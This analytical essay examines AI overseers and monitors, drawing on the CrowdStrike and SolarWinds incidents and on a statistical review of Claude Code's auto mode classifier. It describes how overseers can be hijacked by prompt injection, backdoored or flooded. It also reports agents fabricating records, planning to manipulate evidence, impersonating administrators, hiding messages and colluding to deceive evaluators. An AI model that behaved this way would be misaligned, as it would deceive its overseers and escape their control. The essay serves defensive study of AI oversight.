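1. On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could look for attacks abusing a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 inputs that a pattern could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.
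3. The new feature passed its stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike released four patterns in March and April, all with the same wildcard, and they worked.
4. On 19 July, it released two more patterns, one of which asked for a specific 21st value. The validator compared them with the definitions file, which promised 21 inputs, and passed them.
5. Sensors that received the update looked for the 21st value, read past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

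CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to a Microsoft post quoted in TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Airlines stopped flights, and hospitals and government agencies struggled to work. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to repair each computer by hand unless they could automate the job. A sensor that loads at start-up can crash the machine again before a repair arrives over the network. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

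CrowdStrike's validator missed the error because it compared the engineers' patterns with the same mistaken definitions file that their tool was based on. This was a common-cause failure, in which one wrong number caused both the engineers' error and the validator's failure to catch it. Running the update on a few real computers would have exposed the error at once, because they would have crashed whatever the definitions file contained.

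CrowdStrike said it also trusted this release because earlier ones had succeeded. Those releases were weak evidence, because none of them had used the 21st input.

CrowdStrike's analysis lists six failings and remedies for each, which the company expected to finish by 19 August 2024. Its build tools now check that the code supplies as many inputs as the definitions specify, and the sensor checks the length of the input list before reading from it. Tests try a specific value in every field. The validator rejects patterns that require missing inputs, and every new pattern has its own tests. CrowdStrike releases patterns to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

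Staged release is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage even from faults nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The incident also shows that an equal-standard rule would have to cover the data and instructions that steer a monitor, as well as its code.

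Staged release would have done little against the altered Orion software, which gave no obvious sign of trouble for months. Waiting longer before installing updates reduces the risk from both compromised and faulty updates. However, the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a sensor whose updates are paused keeps working but becomes less effective over time. A monitor's update channel is therefore hard to do without, even though attacks and mistakes can directly reach every customer through it.

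### Failing open and failing closed

Anyone who installs a monitor has to decide what should happen when it breaks. The system can fail open, which lets work continue unwatched, or fail closed, which stops work until the monitor is back. An agent doesn't wait for an overseer that only flags actions or examines records, so the system fails open unless somebody arranges otherwise. If the overseer approves actions, the developer has to choose whether the system fails open or closed.

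The right choice depends on what the unwatched actions could do. In the earlier example, an agent does harm once in 10,000 actions and the overseer catches 90% of the harm. Suppose the overseer breaks down while agents are attempting 10,000 actions. Failing open lets through one harmful action, which the overseer would have had a 90% chance of catching. Failing closed delays 9,999 harmless actions. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile only if preventing one harmful action matters more than avoiding about 11,000 delays. That is unlikely if the agents are tidying documents, but quite likely if they can delete customers' records.

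This calculation assumes that the overseer breaks down by chance. An attacker who can make it break down will do so just before the harmful action, so failing open is then much more dangerous than the average rates suggest. Failing closed lets the attacker halt everyone's work, which is usually the lesser harm but may be their goal.

When the overseer is down, developers can let agents take actions that are easy to undo, and hold the rest or send them to a person. A sandbox like the one around Codex makes this easier, because most actions never need a reviewer. Sending the rest to people works only for short outages, because people soon start approving requests without reading them.

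A developer also has to test that the monitor fails in the chosen way. CrowdStrike had designed the part of its sensor that reads patterns to handle faulty ones, so that the computer could keep running. In July 2024 that part couldn't handle them, and the sensor failed closed in an extreme way that nobody had chosen. It stopped all work on the computers, including work that posed no security risk.

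CISA's order to disconnect Orion was a decision to fail open. Agencies could no longer use Orion to monitor their networks, but that was safer than leaving a compromised monitor inside them. This choice became possible only after FireEye discovered the compromise. Orion had appeared to work normally for the previous eight months, so a rule for what to do when the monitor fails would not have been triggered.

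### Where the likeness to AI overseers ends

Both incidents are relevant to AI overseers because they show the effect of a monitor's access and position. They don't show how well an AI judges, since Orion was not watching AI agents and CrowdStrike stresses that the faulty patterns were separate from Falcon's machine-learning detection. In some respects, an AI overseer can be safer than either product. An attacker who took control of an overseer that only answers yes or no wouldn't gain accounts across a whole network, as the attackers who compromised Orion did. If such an overseer crashed, the agents would stop, but the computers would keep running and people could continue the work by hand. Developers lose these advantages if they give the overseer wide access so that it can investigate for itself.

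Updates may be riskier for AI overseers. Many AI models run on their provider's computers, so the provider can change the model or its instructions for all customers at once, without customers installing anything. Some Orion customers avoided the malicious code because they had not updated, but users of a hosted overseer may not be able to stay on an old version.

A bad update to an AI overseer could also be much harder to notice than CrowdStrike's. If a new version missed 20% of harmful actions instead of 10%, nothing would crash, and a staged release that watches only for crashes and complaints would let it through. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a tester would need to try each version on about 200 harmful cases. Real traffic would supply those cases far too slowly, so the developer needs a prepared set to run before every release. Even when the tests reveal a problem, engineers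 can't trace it to a specific fault, like CrowdStrike's missing 21st input, and correct a line of code.

The biggest difference between the SolarWinds attack and an attack on an AI overseer is how the attacker gets in. The SolarWinds attackers spent about a year inside the company's network before they altered Orion. With prompt injection, an attacker may be able to influence an AI overseer without breaking into the company that made it.

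## How an AI overseer can be hijacked or misled

When Shavit and colleagues proposed using a second AI as a monitor in December 2023, they noted that an input that makes the agent malfunction may make its monitor malfunction too. A prompt injection that takes over both the agent and its overseer is one case of this. An instruction planted on a web page, for example, enters the transcript when the agent opens the page, so the overseer reads it as well. If the overseer follows it, nobody learns that the agent went wrong.

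Inaccurate input can mislead an overseer even when nobody intends an attack. An out-of-date document that describes a live database as a test copy could lead the agent to wipe the database and the overseer to approve. Shavit and colleagues left open how a developer could verify that a monitor catches an agent's mistakes, especially if the two had similar training or the agent is much more capable than the monitor.

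*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025), a survey of threats to systems of interacting agents, lists overseers among the targets of attack. The attacker may be an outsider or the monitored agent itself, which can find and exploit weaknesses in its oversight even without any malicious aim. The survey deliberately covers attacks that are possible but not yet common, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds failures that can happen without an attacker, such as reviewers being unable to keep up.

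An overseer can go wrong because of the material it reads, the agent's account of its own work, the records, the overseer's own training or settings, or the people around it. Each of these needs a different defence.

### The material the overseer reads

Text the agent collects can hijack an overseer by giving it new instructions, or mislead it with a false statement, such as a note claiming that the user has already approved a deletion. In both cases, an outsider sees only one more approval among thousands, and it may come with a sensible reason.

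Willison notes in *New prompt injection papers* that attempts to block or filter prompt injections have not proved reliable enough. He favours limiting what an AI system can do after it reads hostile text, and praises a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent working without supervision to combine at most two of three things: reading untrustworthy material, accessing private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside world.

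An overseer that approves actions doesn't fit this rule well, because it has to read untrustworthy material, often sees private data in the transcript, and allows changes when it approves them. Removing passwords and personal details from the transcript helps, as does limiting the overseer to answering yes or no, but it can still approve something it shouldn't.

Developers can also show the overseer less, as Anthropic does with the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, but the missing text may be what shows that an action is harmful. Dividing a harmful job among agents can easily mislead an overseer that sees too little, since each part can look innocent. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment with two models, a capable one with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Each produced vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts on its own, but together they succeeded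 in 43%, because neither received a request that was both difficult and openly harmful. Those models are now old, but an overseer that reviews one agent at a time would have the same difficulty with newer ones.

### The agent's account of its own work

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work and summarise the result. Shavit and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action, and that an agent asked to justify itself afterwards will probably make up an explanation. An overseer that relies on such accounts can therefore reach wrong verdicts even if the agent isn't trying to deceive it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found its AI analysts too credulous when it investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such errors are hard to notice from outside because the overseer's verdict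 agrees with the agent's summary.

An agent's reasoning is still worth checking. In the Hugging Face attack, agents wrote down plans to manipulate evidence, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces it is malware. A written plan to fake a log is strong grounds for an alarm, but innocent-looking reasoning does little to justify dismissing one. An overseer should therefore use the agent's reasoning mainly to raise suspicion, and check the agent's actions to decide whether the suspicion is justified.

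Developers can also destroy this evidence by accident. If they train an agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor flags, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of the agent's training.

Outside companies may lose access to a model's reasoning for commercial reasons. The Russian news item *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026) reports that some developers deliberately make summaries of their models' reasoning less clear because competitors could train on them. One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity, which the company Goodfire does with small classifiers, on the theory that internal activity is harder to fake than outward behaviour. But this requires access to the inside of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have.

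### The records

An overseer that ignores the agent's explanations and checks the files and logs instead still depends on those records being accurate. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. The agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

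None of these agents was an overseer, but an overseer that only checked whether the file existed would have made the same mistake. Corrupted records can be complete and consistent with one another, so people may notice the error only when they compare the records with an outside source. Records can also have gaps. If several agents share an account, the log doesn't show which of them acted, or for whom.

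The basic defence is to have the log written by the software that carries out the actions and stored where no agent can alter it, much as CISA advised for Orion's logs. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving every running agent its own identity and labelling shared files with their origin. They would have the system recheck permission at each sensitive step and never accept another agent's message as proof of permission. An overseer that finds "the user approved this" in a transcript should look for the approval in a record that only the user can create.

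### Training and settings

Anyone who can change an overseer's model, instructions or alarm threshold can affect all its verdicts at once. Such a change can arrive in a malicious update, like the one in the SolarWinds attack, or a faulty one, like the one that caused the CrowdStrike outage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count poisoned model updates among the threats. They also cite research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. An attacker can build a backdoor into a model so that inspection doesn't reveal it.

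An overseer with a backdoor would do well on ordinary tests and fail only when it encountered the attacker's trigger. Testing the overseer on a prepared set of harmful cases before each release would catch a general decline in its performance, but probably not a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger. The developer therefore has to control who can change the overseer. Monitored agents should have no way to edit its settings or training data, and a second person should approve every change. The model may already have been compromised when the developer obtained it, so the developer also needs safeguards that don't depend on the overseer.

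### The people who set the rules and answer the alarms

An attacker can deceive the person who decides what the overseer should block or whether an alarm is real, without attacking the overseer itself. AI agents have already tried impersonation. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and created an account with a name almost identical to an administrator's. In a separate incident, during security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents used invented human identities to manipulate people. The same approach could work on an employee who can loosen an overseer's rules.

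Overload can make reviewers fail even when nothing deceives them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that a hostile system could deliberately flood reviewers with information so that they stop examining alarms. A manager may mistake this for efficiency because the queue is short and decisions are quick. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before any particular harm gets through.

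One suggestion is to mix known bad cases into the queue and compare how many reviewers catch at their normal pace with how many they catch when they have enough time. If they catch 45 of 50 planted cases with enough time but only 20 at their normal pace, the workload accounts for 25 of the 30 misses. The company should then slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its access and undo its actions. Stopping an agent may not be enough, because other agents it has started can keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown automatically extend to every agent it started, directly or indirectly, and that agents have time limits in case the shutdown doesn't reach them.

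### Why another overseer does not end the regress

A second AI assigned to check the overseer would also have trouble catching these failures. If it read only the overseer's verdicts, it would have too little information to recognise a wrong one, but reading the whole transcript would expose it to the same planted text and false records. Adding a third overseer would not solve this problem.

Suppose each overseer misses 10% of harmful actions, and any of them can block an action. If their errors are independent, two overseers miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Now suppose instead that half of each one's misses come from material that misleads all of them. With *c* as the share of harmful actions that get past every overseer, and *m* as each overseer's miss rate on the rest, the miss rate for *n* overseers is

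*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ.

Here *c* is 5% and *m* is about 5.3%. Two overseers miss 5.3% of harmful actions and three miss 5.01%. Adding more overseers can't bring the miss rate below 5%, and each one adds false alarms. An attacker can raise the miss rate by choosing actions from the 5% that all the overseers miss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also cite work in which models deliberately got past chains of checks by several other models.

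A second overseer can still be worth having, since it nearly halves the misses in this example. But the chain of overseers has to end in a safeguard that doesn't interpret language. If a firewall lets an agent connect to only ten listed addresses, no wording on a web page can make it allow an eleventh. If the agent's payment card has a $200 daily limit, the owner can't lose more than $200 a day through that card, even if the overseer is completely hijacked.

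Such a barrier may contain a programming error, but it is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. The developer can therefore reasonably ask how likely it is to contain any flaw at all, which restores some of the advantage that Littlewood and Rushby found in simple aircraft monitors. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from research on hidden messages between AI models. Even an overseer that reads everything cannot detect some of these messages, so the researchers argue for designs that cap the harm an undetected attack can do.

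IronCurtain, an open-source assistant by the security engineer Niels Provos, is built on this idea. Newman (2026) reports in *This AI Agent Is Designed to Not Go Rogue* that its agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer, and can take only the actions allowed by a policy its owner writes in plain English. A language model helps process the policy and could misinterpret it, but the policy's text comes from the owner, not from a web page the agent visited.

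Fixed limits also have gaps, because they block only the routes that somebody has thought of. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send email but not to take some other action, so it persuades an email's recipient to take that action instead. They also asked how monitors could catch agents that store information on the internet for a later session. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used the German wiki as a message board. Shavit and colleagues also doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents.

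### Willison's case for ordinary logs

Willison would rely much less on AI monitors. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, he warned that an agent doing something malicious may try to fool an AI it suspects is watching it. He pointed out that OpenAI's models had already worked together to deceive an AI that was evaluating them. He would prefer detailed logs of an agent's actions that people can search with ordinary security software. He thinks that much of what went wrong at the AI companies was poor basic security, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough.

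Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, agrees that little of this is new to security specialists. He would control agents' network access on the same principles as ordinary users'.

Network records have an advantage over transcripts because equipment outside the agent's reach can produce them. They can therefore serve as a second source, like the drone monitor's own sensor. Comparing the number of connections in each requires no judgement about meaning. If the transcript lists 40 outgoing connections and the network equipment recorded 43, something is wrong, whatever explanation the agent gives.

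Ordinary tools can't judge intent. A log may show that an agent deleted 4,000 customer records through an account with permission to do so, but the entry is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or only for a count of the records. A fixed rule against all deletions would also block the ones the user wanted. Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, tries to judge each action against what the person asked for, according to its maker, Apollo Research. That requires interpreting language, which exposes Watcher to the attacks that worry Willison. Ordinary tools also raise false alarms, as in Axelsson's office network.

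The newsletter AI as Normal Technology takes a position between the two in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which supports Willison's complaint about basic security. But it also argues that 30-year-old methods are not enough, and it expects control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in new techniques and use them.

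Willison's argument is strongest for harms that a rule can define in advance, such as connecting to a forbidden address or using a password the agent should never have had. An AI's judgment adds little in these cases and gives an attacker something to manipulate. The argument is much weaker for the many actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them, since catching those requires asking a person or letting an AI decide.

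## Claude Code's auto mode: an AI reviewer in place of human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a user's own computer with access to files and the network. It originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, answers these requests instead of the user. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. Because people were already doing the classifier's job, Anthropic could test both on the same commands.

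The classifier mainly targets overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would have allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of the code, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

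An agent can also misjudge how far an action's effects will reach, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen an agent pursue its own goal in practice. Blocking the action works against all of these problems. The designers tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because they had real examples of both.

### Which actions reach the classifier

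Most of Claude Code's actions don't go through the classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so Claude Code can do both without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because programmers keep a version history and can undo the edits. The classifier reviews the rest: operating-system commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and attempts to start helper agents.

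Users can also allow certain commands in advance. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about 48% of people using the command-line version had a rule broad enough to let the agent run practically anything without a check. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular test.

The classifier follows written instructions, part of which are the same for everyone. Users can edit the parts that list trusted systems, forbidden kinds of action and exceptions. Under the fixed part, the classifier must judge a command by what it would do, however the agent has packaged it, and must treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name,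 the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to a colleague.

### Two stages, and what happens after a block

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and decides whether to keep the block. The slower, more compute-intensive stage therefore runs only on the minority of actions that the first stage flags.

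When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This limit keeps the agent from retrying until the reviewer mistakenly allows a harmful action.

In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code still refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, so the agent can keep trying. Unattended runs have therefore lost a useful safeguard. The documented handling of classifier failures is more cautious, since Claude Code denies the action if the classifier fails to produce a verdict.

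### What the classifier does not read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations and tool results, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command.

Removing the explanations keeps the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. An agent about to delete a folder may wrongly claim that the user implicitly agreed earlier, or that the folder is certainly its own. Human reviewers do read such arguments, and an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 suggests that these arguments easily sway even experts. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly set each agent to favour one of two reasonable options in each of four choices of method. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts took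 the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed.

UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* points out that the experiment covered one task, with agents told to argue for a side. The 86% figure is therefore no guide to everyday influence. It is more worrying that people didn't notice the influence. Some 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, and only 15% said where the arguments came from.

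Stripping out tool results protects the classifier against prompt injection, because planted text usually comes from the web pages and files that tools return. The agent still reads them, and an injection may take it over. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The classifier's input doesn't include the file, but it does include the user's messages, and the lack of any request there to send passwords is enough to block the action. Auto mode also has a separate scanner that checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. A successful attack has to get past the scanner, take over the agent, and make it attempt an action that looks like something the user wanted.

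Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced its decisions. When it read only the actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

Because of this restriction, the classifier can't determine where the agent got its facts. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Some deletion commands refer to their target by a label whose value appeared only in earlier output, so the classifier can't determine what they would delete. Claude Code now blocks the most drastic of these commands until the agent writes out the full location or the user names it.

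The current version gives the classifier slightly more information: whether a code repository is public, whether a command would discard unsaved work, and what the project's file of standing instructions says. This should reduce both kinds of error. But someone other than the user may have written the standing instructions, so including them can let in some of the outside text that the restriction had kept out.

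Helper agents create a similar problem. The main agent's task for a helper appears where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier checks the task before the helper starts, while the task is still identifiable as the main agent's. It also reviews the helper's whole history at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it can only attach a warning to the results.

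None of this helps when the bad instruction is in the user's own message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee and tricked them into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send login details to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise predates auto mode, but a classifier that judges actions by what the user wants would not flag such a request. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, including sending code or secrets outside. This reduces the problem, but users who want to send such material must now do it themselves.

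### What the March tests measured

The March post reports errors on real actions by Anthropic's employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

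The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage rightly flagged. In a million actions of which 100 are harmful, the first stage alone would catch 93 and raise about 85,000 false alarms, whereas both together would catch 83 and raise about 4,000. The second stage therefore prevents about 8,000 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful action it lets through. That is a fair trade if a wrongful block only makes the agent try again and the missed action deletes a scratch file, but not if the missed action wipes a customer database. The same two stages handle both cases unless the user adds stricter rules.

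With a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent set out to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. It found apparent permission but did not check whether it covered the action's consequences. Anthropic tried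 rewording the instructions and found no fix that did more good than harm. The problem is probably not specific to one model, because people ask for things loosely and expect the agent to fill in the details. A classifier that read every request narrowly would block many actions they wanted.

The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which is too few to fix the rate with any precision. If the true miss rate were 9%, a sample of 52 would contain nine or more misses only about 4% of the time. If it were 30%, nine or fewer would turn up about 3% of the time. So the result is compatible with anything from roughly 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a possible fraction of 52 at all, and may be an average over repeated runs.)

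The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. They leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the real miss rate is higher if those are also harder for a model to spot. The synthetic test has many cases and gives a more precise estimate, but it is less relevant because it tests for deliberate leaks, while the classifier's everyday job is to catch harm that the agent doesn't intend.

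### The August tests

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published four more tests. It ran or arranged all of them and had a stake in the results.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands planted among approval requests | Anthropic, with 1,053 testers whom it paid through a research vendor | Testers caught 13.6%, the classifier 89% |
| Real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged | Anthropic, with an AI model as grader | Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested: 6.3% of manual sessions, 2.4% of auto mode sessions |
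| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding work | Apollo Research, in a two-week pilot with Anthropic | Misses fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes |
| Prompt injections | Trajectory Labs, on commission from Anthropic | None of 720 attempts succeeded |

The tester study is the most direct comparison of an automated overseer with the people it replaced. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053.

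Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The testers were probably less careful than developers at work, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose, but the study can't show by how much.

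Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have cut the miss rate only from the classifier's 11.0% to 10.4%, a very small improvement for so many interruptions. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), well below their usual 14%, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were also harder for people.

The flagged sessions come from real work, but they are weaker evidence about auto mode's effect on harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to sessions that a safety system had flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. An AI model graded the sessions, and it may have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier. However, auto mode sessions tend to run longer,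 which gives the agent more chances to do damage, so the comparison may understate auto mode's safety.

Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then sensibly tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half the attacks in that set that the old one had missed and let through about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it paid Apollo, which itself sells a monitor for coding agents.

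The injection result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks against the models without auto mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. By comparison, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's full access and 5.83% under Codex's Auto-review, so Auto-review had many more attacks to stop. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

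The number 720 also overstates how much ground the test covered. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. With no successes in *n* separate attempts, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which gives 0.4% for 720 attempts. But a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so the second to tenth runs add less than new scenarios would. If *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the test is worth

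720 / (1 + 9*r*)

separate attempts. If runs of the same scenario always ended alike, *r* would be 1 and the test would be worth 72 attempts, with an upper limit of about 4%. At *r* = 0.5 it is worth 131, and the limit is 2.3%. Even these limits hold only for attacks like the 72, and an attacker is free to invent others. Outside researchers have since reported getting past auto mode, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

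### Is a tired human the right standard?

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests, and it clearly was. Whether that is the right standard depends on why the average user does so badly and on what the user would have done without auto mode.

The approval rates are the best-known evidence of carelessness, but alone they prove little. Users approved 93% of requests according to the March post and 97% according to the August one, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% if one request in 10,000 were harmful. The tester study is much stronger evidence because the correct response in that study was always to refuse.

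Research suggests that much of the difficulty of human oversight comes from the job itself. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They connect this with the irony of automation, described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, in which the more a machine does, the less practised its operators are when they have to step in. Passi and Singh add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting errors.

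Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly, most of them daily. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail, but these interviews suggest that skilled people limit their attention on purpose. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

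Claude Code users pay more attention when approving a whole plan than when approving a single command. They reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste or design rather than danger, but they still show that users read the plan and disagreed with it, while most command approvals don't show that anyone read the request. Users review a plan when they have stopped to think, and they can judge it by what they want, whereas approving a command means judging a technical detail in the middle of other work.

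This exposes a flaw in using the average user as the standard. The company that sells the overseer also designs the approval requests, and the harder those requests make the user's job, the easier it is for the overseer to do better than the user. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without those conditions, a user is mostly there to take the blame. Reviewers who see few requests, with enough context and time for each, would be a fairer human baseline. Anthropic's study didn't include such a group, so it shows that auto mode beats the old approval requests, but not whether it beats good human review.

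For many users, the old approval requests are still the right baseline for judging auto mode, and for some they overstate the oversight that was in place. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval altogether. Someone who works that way loses nothing by switching to auto mode and gains a check that stops most dangerous commands.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each command, and it advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because the user has to notice that such a change is coming while in a mode meant to remove approval requests. Users can make this easier by writing a rule that always requires their approval for chosen commands, such as those that publish software to customers. Telling the agent "wait until I review before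 deploying" also works for a while, since the classifier treats it as a reason to block. Unlike a written rule, though, that instruction may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, as Anthropic warns.

Auto mode replaces a safeguard instead of adding one, and the aviation rule is strictest for monitors that do this. An AI overseer should replace human approval only if it is more reliable than a tired human, but meeting that minimum doesn't show that it is good enough for the work people hand over once it is in place.

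### When more work cancels the gain

The number of dangerous commands that get through is the number the agent attempts multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. In the tester study, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so auto mode cuts the miss rate about eightfold. Auto mode would lose this advantage if the agent attempted more than about eight times as many dangerous commands because it can run unattended.

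The increase in dangerous commands that would cancel auto mode's benefit depends a good deal on the assumptions. This table gives that break-even point for two miss rates, one from the tester study and one from the 52 real overeager actions.

| Share that human review would catch | Classifier misses 11% | Classifier misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no approval requests) | 9.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 13.6% (the paid testers) | 7.8 times | 5.0 times |
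| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 0.9 times | 0.6 times |

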